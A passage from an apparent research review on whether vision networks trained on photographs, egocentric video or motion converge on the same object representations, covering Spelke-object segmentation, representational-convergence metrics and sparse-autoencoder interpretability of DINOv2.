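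People also frame the world by looking at it, since the eye sees sharply only near the centre of gaze. In *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025) tested whether focusing on the area around a person's gaze helps a network learn. They took 64 million frames from Ego4D, about 3,600 hours of video from 931 people wearing head cameras, and cropped each frame to a square around the wearer's gaze. Eye trackers had recorded gaze for only 45 hours of the video, so they used a network to predict it for the rest.

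The network was a ResNet-50, not a ViT. It learned to give similar vectors to crops from nearby moments in a video. Training on the gaze-centred squares instead of whole frames raised ImageNet accuracy from 49.0 to 50.6 percent and accuracy on pet breeds from 34.9 to 47.6 percent. It also raised accuracy from 25.9 to 30.4 percent on CORe50, which shows familiar objects against new backgrounds, but lowered it slightly on two easy datasets with ten categories each.

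With squares 336 pixels wide, cut from 540-pixel frames, the network relied more on the object and less on the background. The effect reversed with 112-pixel squares, which often can't hold a whole object. The network got steadily worse at recognizing scenes, such as kitchens and beaches, as the squares shrank.

This experiment made first-person video more like photographs, and the network became more object-centred as a result. That supports one part of the photograph explanation, that framing helps. But all the tests measure recognition, so they don't show whether the network became better at grouping patches that belong together.

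Little of the effect depends on gaze. As a control, Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained another network on squares cut from the middle of every frame. The network trained on gaze-centred squares scored less than one point higher in four of five groups of tests. The exception was recognising individual objects, where it scored 67.0 against 62.8, and most of that gap came from CORe50.

Cropping to the middle of the frame also tends to select what people are doing, because they turn their heads towards it. Squares cut from random positions would show how much of the benefit comes from a narrower view alone.

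### Finding objects after an hour of walking

Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured object discovery in *Towards Stable Self-Supervised Object Representations in Unconstrained Egocentric Video*. They trained small ViTs from scratch on a single 65-minute video of a walk through Zurich, then tested them on the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs. The table gives CorLoc, the percentage of images in which a predicted box correctly locates an object.

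| Method | How the network learns | CorLoc |
|---|---|---|
| EgoViT (their own) | Matches object-like regions across frames, with help from depth | 45.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | Tells crops of one image from crops of others | 43.1 |
| AttMask | Like iBOT, but hides the patches with the most attention | 37.8 |
| DINO | Matches crops to a teacher's output | 37.2 |
| iBOT | Like DINO, but also predicts hidden patches | 36.3 |
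| MAE | Fills in hidden patches | 35.9 |
| SimCLR | Tells crops of one image from crops of others | 35.5 |
| DoRA | Follows regions through the video | 24.1 |

DINO and MAE score almost the same, which fits the crop argument, since matching crops should give DINO little advantage on a cluttered street. But MoCo-v3 and SimCLR both learn from crops and differ by 7.6 points, so other details of training matter too. DoRA's last place is surprising because its developers designed it for these walking videos. Tan and colleagues re-implemented every method, so the ranking may partly reflect how well each one suited the settings they used for all of them.

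At least some of this ability came from the video. In shorter runs of 40 passes through the data, the DINO baseline scored 27.5, about ten points lower than after 320 passes. Both networks have the same architecture, so architecture alone can't produce that improvement.

The test depends on photographers more than the training does. The VOC images are framed photographs, and a box fixed in the middle of each one would often overlap the main object. The main comparison includes neither a fixed central box nor a network with random weights. The CorLoc of 37.2 is also far below the 68.7 that Lin and colleagues measured on similar photographs for a larger DINO trained on ImageNet. But ImageNet is also far more varied than one walk, so the gap can't be attributed to framing alone. Variety seems to help, since training EgoViT on the full set of walking videos raised its CorLoc to 50.2.

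EgoViT did not learn from first-person video alone, because its depth information came from Depth Anything V2, a network already trained on other images. Removing the depth information lowered CorLoc from 38.3 to 35.9 in the shorter runs.

### Objects as things that move together

Outlines drawn by annotators raise the same worry as photographs. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others found that infants in their first months divide what they see into bounded units that move as wholes. Computer-vision researchers have used this finding to define an object without relying on categories. They define a Spelke object as a collection of physical stuff that moves together when something acts on it.

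Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference*, give a precise version. Two pieces a and b belong to the same Spelke object if, under any actions that keep one of them moving,

|v_a − v_b| / |v| ≈ 0

where v_a and v_b are the motions of the two pieces and v is the overall motion. If someone pushes a mug 10 centimetres across a table, the handle and the body both move 10 centimetres, so the ratio is 0. The table doesn't move, so the ratio for mug and table is 1. A coat moves with the person wearing it until she takes it off, and that one action is enough to make them two objects. The definition therefore settles a case that the natural abstraction hypothesis left open.

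Motion also fits the mathematics of natural latents better than brightness did. When a rigid object slides without turning, any one patch is enough to determine the velocity of the whole object (redundancy). Once that velocity is known, the patches' motions carry no further information about each other (mediation). Adding a second object that moves independently breaks redundancy, because a patch of the first gives no information about the velocity of the second. So, at least for rigid objects, the patches that share a natural latent are the patches of a single object.

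If this is why people and infants see objects, we have reason to expect other learners exposed to motion to find the same ones. Networks trained on still photographs get no motion data, so it would be more surprising if their groupings matched Spelke objects.

### Learning to group from motion

Chen and colleagues built a network called EISEN that learns from video which parts of a still image would move together. For each pair of points, the training signal follows three rules:

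- If one point moves and the other doesn't, they belong to different objects.
- If both move as part of the same motion, they belong to the same object.
- If neither moves, the pair provides no evidence and the loss ignores it.

A robot arm carrying a lid would break the second rule, because the arm and the lid move together. EISEN therefore trains in rounds. In the first round, it mainly learns the arm, which moves more than anything else. In the next, it treats the arm's motion as already explained and uses the remaining motion to find the lid. On real robot videos, mean IoU rose from 33.6 to 45.3 and then 55.1 percent over three rounds.

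They also compared EISEN with DINO in simulated rooms, where an invisible force pushes objects around. Both networks supplied a measure of how strongly each pair of patches belongs together (for DINO, its attention maps), and four algorithms used these values to group the patches into objects. The scores are mean IoU in percent.

| Grouping algorithm | DINO | EISEN |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral clustering | 35.4 | 6.2 |
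| Label propagation | 13.5 | 8.4 |
| Affinity propagation | 25.5 | 31.9 |
| EISEN's own | 54.5 | 68.4 |

DINO's score of 54.5 is fairly high for a network trained on still images, given that EISEN had trained on motion in these same rooms. But the same DINO maps scored only 13.5 with another algorithm, so much of the result depends on how the researcher groups the patches. DINO beat EISEN with two of the four algorithms.

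Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a network that groups things by shared motion may not be able to learn about things that rarely move, such as houses and street signs. People still easily see these as objects.

### Poking a picture

Members of the same group later built a benchmark for Spelke objects in ordinary images and compared several networks on it in *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025). One was their own SpelkeNet, which learned from about 7,000 hours of video to predict how things in a picture might move. To find an object, they specify that one spot in the image moves in some direction (a "virtual poke"), and SpelkeNet predicts the motion everywhere else. They repeat this for eight directions and keep the region that consistently moves with the poke.

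The other networks received the same starting point on each object. The DINO and DINOv2 results come from thresholding the attention map at that point. SAM2 is a segmentation network trained on human outlines, and CWM is an earlier network that also predicts motion. Recall here is the share of true objects found, averaged over increasingly strict overlap requirements.

| Network | Mean IoU (%) | Recall (%) |
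|---|---|---|
| SpelkeNet | 68.1 | 54.1 |
| SAM2 | 62.3 | 48.2 |
| DINO, base size | 49.9 | 27.1 |
| DINOv2, large | 49.3 | 25.2 |
| CWM | 48.1 | 32.7 |
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5 | 22.5 |

DINO tended to merge neighbouring objects of the same category, much as DINOv2's late layers merged identical cars. A trained probe could still separate overlapping deer, so the low scores may be due more to the attention map than to what the network encodes.

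The gap also narrows when the networks have to find every object without being given a starting point. ProMerge, a method built on label-free image features, scored 0.36 and SpelkeNet scored 0.38 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed objects and false detections.

The benchmark doesn't record any motion, despite its name. To build most of it, Venkatesh and colleagues started with internet images and outlines that people had already drawn on them. They removed regions such as sky and ground, then removed by hand things that don't move, such as sinks and traffic signs. The test therefore relies on human outlines and judgements about what could move.

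SpelkeNet's objects don't always satisfy the strict definition, either. When the researchers poked the bottom of a stack, the segment included everything resting on it. Chen and colleagues' definition covers every kind of action, not just poking, so the things in a stack are separate objects because someone can lift the top one by itself.

### Segmentation learned from children's video

The strongest evidence against a purely photographic explanation comes from Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a ViT on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 young children. The network receives one full frame and 10 percent of the patches from a frame less than half a second later, and predicts the remaining patches. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the visible patches of the second mainly provide information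 about how things have moved.

The researchers again use a small intervention to find an object. They shift one patch on the object, let the network predict the resulting frame, and see which other pixels move with the patch. On the Spelke benchmark, this network was competitive with versions of Mask2Former, a segmentation model trained on human outlines, and scored slightly below SAM2. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks. The training used no photographs, labels or matching of crops.

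It is less clear how much of the success comes from the network and how much from the poke. When Aw and colleagues compared patches by the similarity of their vectors rather than poking the network, it did worse than DINOv3 at segmentation. They also trained a control network that was given about half of each frame. Its patch similarities were much like the original's, but poking it worked far worse. So networks with similar relationships between patches can still differ greatly in what they can predict about motion.

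The poke builds the definition of a Spelke object into the test, because it tests what moves along with a given patch. A good answer shows that the network has learned which parts of the world move together, but not that it stores "this object" as a separate variable. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have given infants similar built-in procedures for reading objects out of learned predictions. On that view, learners with the same knowledge of motion might still need the same procedure to arrive at the same objects.

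Segmentation also developed slowly, needing 70 percent of the training to reach most of its eventual improvement, compared with 5 percent for judging depth. That could be one reason networks trained on little first-person video look poor at objects, although the two tests differ in difficulty.

### Chicks raised with one object

Head-camera studies can't control what a child sees the rest of the time. With newborn chicks, researchers can control everything the animals see from hatching, because chicks can walk on their first day and need no parental care. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) summarises earlier experiments in which chicks raised with a single object could pick objects out of a scene, bind each object's features together and recognise objects from new angles.

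Chicks have never seen a photograph, so the way photographers frame their subjects can't explain how chicks pick out objects. But when a chick is raised with only one object, its surroundings single out that object more strongly than any photograph does. Chicks also hatch with a visual system shaped by evolution, so their success doesn't show that a general learner would find the object from the same views.

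Matched experiments could help with that last point. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes raising chicks and artificial agents in the same visual environments. Most chicks learned to recognise their object across large changes in its appearance. Only some of the agents even learned to prefer their object, and the agents' recognition differed significantly from the chicks'. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) extends the comparison to ViTs.

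The shared-environment experiment tested recognition, which a learner could achieve without separating the object from its background. To test parsing, researchers could show a chick and a ViT the same views of one object against one background, then check whether each can pick the object out of a cluttered scene.

### The same scenes with and without a photographer

A network can evidently learn a good deal about objects without composed photographs, but such photographs may still explain why objects stand out so clearly in DINO's maps. The studies above can't settle this, because first-person video differs from ImageNet in variety, blur and clutter as well as framing. For example, all four changed together when Aw and colleagues retrained DINOv3 on children's video as a baseline.

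A better experiment would change only the framing:

1. Carry cameras that film in every direction through many different places, so that nobody has to aim them.
2. From each moment, cut one picture as a photographer would, with an object in the middle, and another of the same size in a random direction.
3. Train DINO and MAE from scratch on each set of pictures.
4. Test all four networks, and one with random weights, on objects away from the centre of new scenes. Take the true borders from recordings of people picking the objects up, and fix the layer and threshold in advance.

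The result for each training method could be expressed as

share kept = (unframed − random) / (framed − random)

where each term is a network's object score. With Caron and colleagues' scores for random weights (22.0) and DINO (45.9), a DINO that scored 40 after training on unframed pictures would keep 18.0/23.9, or 75 percent, of the benefit.

The photograph explanation predicts a share near 0 for both methods, while the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts a large share for both, given enough varied data. A low share for DINO and a high one for MAE would suggest that the crops are responsible. Running a same-object probe on the same networks would also show whether framing changes the information they encode about objects or only how prominent that information is in their maps. The head-camera results make the second possibility more likely, since DINO trained on children's video had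 less object-centred attention, but a network built to predict motion still segmented objects well when trained on children's video.

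## Do models trained in different ways agree with one another?

The ranking of training objectives changes from study to study. MAE ranks last in the current version of the same-object probe, in the middle on the two-dot task, and among the best at separating figure from ground. Supervised DeiT III networks do poorly on the two-dot task, yet one of them has the highest figure-ground score of all 25 networks on photographs. Differences between the tests explain much of this variation, so networks could still converge on the same objects whatever their training.

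### Three studies in one table

The table gives percent accuracy for Li and colleagues' same-object probe, for the two-dot readout in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), and for the probes in *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*. The bottom row gives the accuracy achievable without a network, by always answering "different", by guessing, or by using only a patch's location.

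| Network | Same object (Large) | Two dots (Base) | Figure-ground, photographs (Base / Large) | Figure-ground, random textures (Base / Large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | – | 91.9 | 97.3 / 97.4 | 95.7 / 96.7 |
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 96.2 / 96.8 | 93.3 / 95.8 |
| DINO | – | 76.5 | 97.5 / – | 93.9 / – |
| MAE | 76.3 | 80.7 | 97.9 / 98.1 | 95.9 / 94.7 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | – | 96.6 / 97.0 | 96.0 / 96.6 |
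| DeiT III (supervised) | – | 72.2 | 97.9 / 98.2 | 94.0 / 94.6 |
| Original ViT design (supervised) | 84.2 | – | 97.2 / 97.1 | 89.8 / 90.9 |
| No network | 72.6 | 50.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 |

Five base-size models appear in both the two-dot and the figure-ground study: the three DINO generations, MAE and DeiT III. Their ranking on the two-dot task correlates at about −0.7 with their ranking on photographs and at 0.1 with that on random textures. Five models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but there is no sign of a common ranking.

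### Foreground is not the same as objects

Suppose an image of a room is divided into 100 patches, with five objects of 12 patches each in front of a wall that fills the other 40. A network that separates foreground from background perfectly would score 100 percent on figure-ground. If a pair probe can extract only this distinction from the network, it would answer "same object" whenever two patches are both foreground or both wall. It would wrongly join 1,440 of the 4,950 pairs and score 71 percent, which is lower than the 78 percent it would get by always answering "different".

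The figure-ground probes were trained on photographs with one dominant object, where the foreground and the object are the same thing. Li and colleagues used scenes with many objects, so MAE could encode the foreground very well and still fail their same-object probe.

The two-dot task falls between these cases. Its readout only has to detect whether the second dot is on the central object, while Li and colleagues' probe has to work for any pair in the scene. MAE's middling two-dot score is roughly what one would expect if the network encodes the main object better than it separates the others.

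### Layers, sizes and recipes

Adeli and colleagues used the last layer of every network, while the other two studies chose each network's best layer. The last layer suits DINOv3, whose affinity maps follow objects more closely in deeper layers, but probably not DeiT III, whose attention follows objects less well in its last blocks.

The choice of layer can't explain MAE's poor same-object score, however, because MAE stays close to the baseline across layers in Li and colleagues' results. The supervised ViT's score in the same comparison is fairly constant across layers, so DeiT III's loss of object information in late layers may come more from its training recipe than from training on labels in general.

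The training recipe also affects figure-ground scores. With random textures, the large DeiT III scores 94.6 percent, the improved version of the original ViT 90.9 and FlexiViT 89.5. All three learned from ImageNet labels, yet their scores span 5.1 points, which is more than the gap between the large DINOv3 and the large MAE.

In these comparisons, model size matters less than training method. The four sizes of DINOv2 score within 3.5 points of one another on the same-object probe, while the large DINOv2 and MAE differ by 13.9 points.

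In the figure-ground study, the four types of training also accounted for 27 to 49 percent of the variance in the networks' ranks, depending on the images. On photographs, only masked image modelling and image-text training differed significantly from each other. The self-distilled group, which contains all the DINO generations, did not differ significantly from any other group on any of the six tests. The group has only five networks, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference, but its large lead on pairs of patches clearly doesn't carry over to figure and ground.

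### Accuracy and agreement

None of these scores directly measures agreement between networks. Two networks that each answer 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly might agree on anywhere from 60 to 100 percent of them. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent.

When two networks both score high, their probes must agree on most patches. The two lowest figure-ground scores on photographs are 95.8 and 96.2 percent, so even those two networks' probes must agree on at least 92 percent of patches when tested on the same ones. The probes therefore largely agree about where the main object is, although they all learned from the same human outlines. On the convexity pictures, the median network scores 63.2 percent, and two networks with that score could agree on anywhere from 26 to 100 percent of patches. Counting how often networks make the same mistakes on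 those pictures would give better evidence of convergence than comparing their scores.

Attention maps provide some older evidence that doesn't need a probe. In *Teaching Matters*, the attention of MoCo, MAE and BEiT could overlap with objects as much as DINO's. MAE and BEiT aren't trained to match crops, so crop matching isn't necessary for attention to focus on objects.

The same study averaged the class token's attention over 5,000 images. In layers 7 to 12, the averages showed compact blobs for DINO and MoCo, a variety of patterns for MAE and BEiT, and sparse, repeating patterns for supervised and CLIP networks. Networks with similar overlap scores can therefore distribute their attention quite differently. The averages are weaker evidence about objects than the overlap scores, because an average over thousands of images can't show the outline of an object in any one of them.

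Architecture can also change the result. In 2023, researchers reported that segmentation can appear under ordinary supervised training in CRATE, a "white-box" transformer whose layers are derived from an explicit mathematical goal. Training with labels therefore doesn't always lead to the lack of clear objects seen in the last layer of a supervised ViT. But CRATE's design pushes its vectors towards simple, low-dimensional structure, so the grouping may come as much from the design as from the images.

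### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more broadly that networks trained on different data, for different tasks and even on different kinds of input are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either should recover the same world behind them.

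They suggest three causes:

- **More tasks.** Each task rules out representations that can't solve it, so a network that has to solve many tasks has fewer representations to choose from.
- **More capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to get close to it.
- **Simplicity.** Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with size.

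Huh and colleagues count masked autoencoding as many tasks, because each random mask poses a new problem, and ImageNet classification as one. If the first cause is right, MAE should therefore be closer to other broadly trained networks than a supervised network is. On the same-object probe, however, the supervised network's score is closer to DINOv2's than MAE's is. This is only mild evidence against the prediction, since networks can get similar scores with different vectors.

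Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world of separate events. Their learner is contrastive, meaning that it learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. At the optimum, the similarity of two observations a and b is

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

If dogs appear in 5 percent of moments, leashes in 4 percent and both in 2 percent, the ratio is 0.02 / (0.05 × 0.04) = 10. Dogs and leashes occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, so their vectors should be similar. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the ratio is the same for pictures and words, and both learners learn the same similarities.

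Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument holds strictly only when observations lose no information. Photographs do lose information, because many different scenes can produce the same picture. The argument also covers only a particular family of contrastive learners, so it doesn't explain why DINO, MAE and a supervised classifier should agree.

### Measuring agreement by shared neighbours

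To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues find each image's k nearest neighbours in both and count how many they share:

score = average over images i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) is the set of the k images whose vectors in network A are most similar to image i's. Because only neighbours count, the vectors can have different lengths and point in different directions.

Suppose there are five pictures: a dog on grass, a dog on a sofa, a cat on grass, a cat on a sofa and a horse on grass. Network A gives more weight to the animal and network B gives more weight to the setting. The table lists each picture's two nearest neighbours, closest first.

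| Picture | Network A | Network B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, grass | Dog on sofa, cat on grass | Cat on grass, horse | 1 of 2 |
| Dog, sofa | Dog on grass, cat on sofa | Cat on sofa, dog on grass | 2 of 2 |
| Cat, grass | Cat on sofa, dog on grass | Dog on grass, horse | 1 of 2 |
| Cat, sofa | Cat on grass, dog on sofa | Dog on sofa, cat on grass | 2 of 2 |
| Horse, grass | Dog on grass, cat on grass | Dog on grass, cat on grass | 2 of 2 |

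The networks share 8 of 10 neighbours, for a score of 0.8. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5 on average. If only the closest neighbour counts (k = 1), the networks share a neighbour only for the horse and score 0.2, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. The same two networks can therefore look similar or unrelated depending on k.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a range of other visual tasks shared more neighbours with each other than weak models did. They also compared vision models with language models on Wikipedia images and captions, and better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the score only reached 0.16, which would mean sharing fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

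They also offer an explanation for convergence that doesn't depend on networks capturing the structure of reality. AI researchers often use the same hardware and try to imitate human reasoning, which could push networks towards similar, human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### How the two hypotheses differ

The Platonic hypothesis concerns similarities between whole inputs, such as two photographs. According to this hypothesis, networks keep more and more of the same information about reality as they become more capable. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns the concepts a learner uses for parts of the world, such as a dog or its position. Learners, according to this second hypothesis, drop most information and agree on the few summaries that remain.

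The Platonic hypothesis and the natural abstractions hypothesis could each hold without the other. Two networks might assign the same similarity to every pair of photographs without dividing the world into separate concepts. That would fit the Platonic hypothesis, but natural abstractions require discrete concepts. Or both networks might have the same concept of a dog but weight it differently when comparing photographs, as networks A and B did with animals and settings. Their shared concept would then be hard to detect from the neighbour score.

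The Platonic hypothesis is also about a trend, so a low score today doesn't refute it if scores keep rising.

### Corrections for chance

A 2025 study by Raugel and colleagues examined how model size, training time and data affect convergence. Since then, much of the dispute has been about whether measures of convergence exaggerate it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two ways larger networks can look more alike without being more alike.

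The first is width, the number of entries in each vector. It affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all pairwise similarities at once:

CKA = tr(K_A K_B) / √(tr(K_A²) tr(K_B²))

where K_A is the table of similarities between all pairs of images in network A, after subtracting the average vector. Finite samples always contain some accidental correlations, and wider vectors have more room for them. For unrelated vectors of independent random numbers, CKA is roughly (d/n)/(1 + d/n), where d is the width and n the number of images. With 1,000 images, that gives 0.28 for vectors of 384 numbers and 0.51 for vectors of 1,024. Real networks' entries are correlated, which reduces the effect. The neighbour score doesn't have this problem, since its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 images.

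The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 24-layer networks have 576, so the deeper networks have more chances to match well by chance alone. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected gain from chance is at most proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of pairs, so going from 144 to 576 pairs raises that limit by about 13 percent.

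Their correction works by shuffling:

1. Shuffle the images of one network, so that each image's vector in A is paired with a random image's vector in B.
2. Compute the score again, and repeat this many times.
3. Set a threshold that unrelated pairings rarely exceed. Scores below it become 0, and the rest are rescaled so that perfect agreement is still 1.
4. If the reported score is the best over all layers, search all layers again for every shuffle.

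After this correction, the upward trend in CKA and similar global measures largely disappears. The overlap in nearest neighbours remains clearly above chance, even between vision and language models, but the distances to those neighbours don't match. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic claim rather than a refutation.

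### Is the global trend really gone?

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) criticizes this correction, arguing that the global trend may disappear because Gröger and colleagues correct a maximum over layers. This could happen, for example, if layers differ in how much they match by chance. In an invented example, one pair of layers is related and scores 0.30, against a chance level of 0.10, while another pair is unrelated but scores 0.35 by chance. The best match is 0.35 both before and after shuffling, so the corrected score is 0, even though the first pair is well above its own chance level. Correcting each pair separately would keep the first pair's signal, but the analysis would then have to account for the number of pairs tested.

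Another proposal, from *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), separates the pattern of relations between images from the distances between them. It combines the neighbour score with the overlap between two spanning trees, which measures global structure. A spanning tree links all the images without loops and keeps the total length of the links as small as possible.

*From Plato to Aristotle* finds that this measure mostly repeats the overlap between closest neighbours. This is to be expected because, if all the distances differ, the tree always includes the link between each image and its closest neighbour. Among n images there are at least n/2 such links, and the whole tree has only n − 1, so at least half of the links in this global measure are local.

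The evidence for local agreement is therefore fairly solid, but the stronger claim that models share one geometry is unproven. *From Plato to Aristotle* makes a similar criticism of the original hypothesis of nearly complete agreement, which was based on shared neighbours, one of the weakest kinds of agreement.

### A theorem about nearly equal predictions

Some recent theory is about when learners that make similar predictions must also have similar internal structure. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) models a learner's picture of the world as a transducer, a system with hidden states. At each step, the transducer takes in an action, produces an observation and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on its current state.

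Two transducers can make identical predictions with different hidden states. A transducer that alternates between outputting 0 and 1 needs only two states, but a loop of four states can produce the same sequence. Merging the first state with the third and the second with the fourth turns the larger transducer into the smaller one. If all transducers with the same predictions could be reduced to a single smallest version, that version would be a natural candidate for what different learners share.

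Ordinary transducers often have no single smallest version. Cifuentes proves that allowing small errors in the merging doesn't solve this, because some simple patterns of prediction have implementations that remain far apart. The result is better for linear transducers, whose states are vectors updated by matrices. If two sets of predictions differ by a small enough amount ε, the smallest linear transducer for one maps onto the smallest for the other with an error of at most Γε. The constant Γ depends on the target predictions, which must require only finitely many dimensions. A similar result holds, under further assumptions, for predictive transducers, in which the current state, action and observation together determine the next state.

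This addresses a gap in Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem, which assumes that two agents make exactly the same predictions. But it applies only to the smallest transducers, and a trained network may not be close to one. Cifuentes notes that no experiment has yet found a linear transducer inside a modern network. DINO and MAE also produce different kinds of output, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as two learners with slightly different predictions.

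### Whole images and the objects in them

Two networks can agree perfectly on whole-image vectors and still find different objects. Suppose each network summarises an image by averaging its patch vectors. In the toy image of a dog on grass, the first network's vectors are (2, 1) for the head, (2, 0) for the body, and (0, 2) and (−1, 2) for the grass, and their average is (0.75, 1.25). A second network might swap the vectors of the body and the upper grass patch. The average is the same, so the image keeps all its neighbours, but the head's affinity map now groups the head with the grass beside it.

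The reverse is also possible. If a third network rotates all four vectors by 90 degrees, every similarity within the image stays the same, so the method still finds the same dog. But the average becomes (−1.25, 0.75), perpendicular to the original. A network that rotated each photograph's patches by a different angle could have completely different neighbours from the first network and still find the same objects.

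One could instead apply the neighbour score to patches, by checking whether two networks match each patch with the same similar patches within an image. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling would be too weak a control for this, because almost any network represents nearby patches similarly, and two networks that only grouped each patch with its surroundings would agree almost perfectly. Comparing one network's map of a photograph with another network's map of a different photograph would show how much agreement comes from position alone.

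The two levels can differ in trained networks. In the experiment by Adeli and colleagues, supervised ViTs predicted human reaction times better after copying the similarities between DINOv3's patches, but not after copying its class token.

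## What shared objects would let an interpretability researcher conclude

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network works by examining its internal vectors and weights, and they usually have to start again with every new network. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, networks should contain variables for things people recognise, and a variable found in one network should have a counterpart in the next. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as finding "a canonical basis for understanding model internals", which could make it easier to manage the risks of many different networks. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) want experts to be able to analyse concepts "once rather than repeatedly for each architecture".

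Whether agreement about objects supports this hope depends on what the networks agree on.

### Four levels of agreement

| Level | What two networks share | How to test it | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable information | The same facts can be read from both | Train a probe on each network | Building a detector for each network, given labelled examples |
| Similarity structure | The same patches or images are similar in both | Compare affinity maps or nearest neighbours | Predicting one network's groupings from the other's |
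| Internal features | Both have a variable that responds to the same thing | Find features in each network and match them | Carrying a label such as "dog" from one network to the other |
| Causal use | The variable affects both outputs in the same way | Change the variable and compare the effects | Predicting what an edit to either network will do |

Most of the evidence about objects concerns decodable information and similarity. Li and colleagues' ablation of the binding signal comes closer to showing causal use, but they tested only DINOv2.

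### Two networks with the same affinity maps

An invented example shows how networks can agree on similarity but not on features. Two networks process a photograph with a dog on the left and grass on the right, then its mirror image. Network R encodes regions, with one number for dog and one for grass. Network B encodes the border, also with two numbers per patch. The first is always 1, and the second is +1 for patches left of the border and −1 for patches right of it.

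| Patch | Network R | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph, dog (left) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Original photograph, grass (right) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Mirror image, grass (left) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Mirror image, dog (right) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |

In both networks, the cosine similarity is 1 for two patches in the same region and 0 for two patches in different regions of the same picture. All the affinity maps therefore match, and a same-object probe could score 100 percent on either network.

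But the first number in network R follows the dog from left to right, and nothing in network B does, so a researcher who had labelled that number "dog" could not apply the label to anything in network B. Editing the networks also has different effects. Setting R's first number to 0 erases the dog and leaves the grass unchanged, whereas setting B's second number to 0 gives every patch the vector (1, 0), which makes the dog indistinguishable from the grass.

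Researchers could not detect the difference from the original photograph alone, because a single linear map turns R's vectors for that photograph into B's. The mirror image requires a different map. To find out whether two networks share features, researchers therefore have to check what each feature responds to across many images.

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

A single entry in a patch vector often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks represent more properties than their vectors have entries, by giving each property a direction that combines many entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions from a frozen network's vectors. For a vector a, it computes

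z = TopK(W(a − b)), â = zD

where b is a learned offset. The matrix W gives a score to every candidate feature, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to 0. D is the dictionary, which contains one direction per feature. Training brings the reconstruction â close to a. Since only k features can be active at once, the SAE does best with features that capture recurring patterns. It might rebuild a patch from a dog's ear as 2 × "ear" + 1 × "fur", for example.

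Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE on the base-size DINOv2, whose vectors have 768 entries. The SAE's dictionary has 32,000 features, which they call concepts, with about eight active per token. The reconstructions captured over 88 percent of the variance. Ordinary SAEs tend to find different features each time they are trained. To make the results more repeatable, Fel and colleagues required every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real DINOv2 vectors.

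### Borders, surroundings and depth

To see which concepts matter for a task, Fel and colleagues trained a linear readout for it and calculated how much each concept contributed to the readout's output.

For segmentation on ADE20K, the 50 most important concepts all fired along object contours. A ranking of the top 50 can't show that the other 31,950 contribute nothing, so it doesn't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that segmentation relies "exclusively" on boundary detectors. The result also doesn't show that DINOv2 encodes only borders, as network B does, since Thasarathan and colleagues found features in DINOv2 that cover foregrounds and dog faces. DINOv2 may encode both regions and borders, with the segmentation readout relying mainly on borders.

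Classification used a wider range of concepts. For many ImageNet classes, one of the top concepts fired everywhere except on the object. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They stop firing when the object is masked out, so they aren't ordinary background detectors. They may encode a kind of negation, such as "there is a rabbit, but not in this patch". The paper also allows that DINOv2 may spread evidence about the rabbit over the rest of the image.

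Someone who looked only at where an Elsewhere concept fires might label it "grass". Such a concept could also produce a good affinity map for the wrong reason. If it is active in all the patches around a rabbit, those patches become more similar to one another, and the rabbit stands out even if no feature fires on it.

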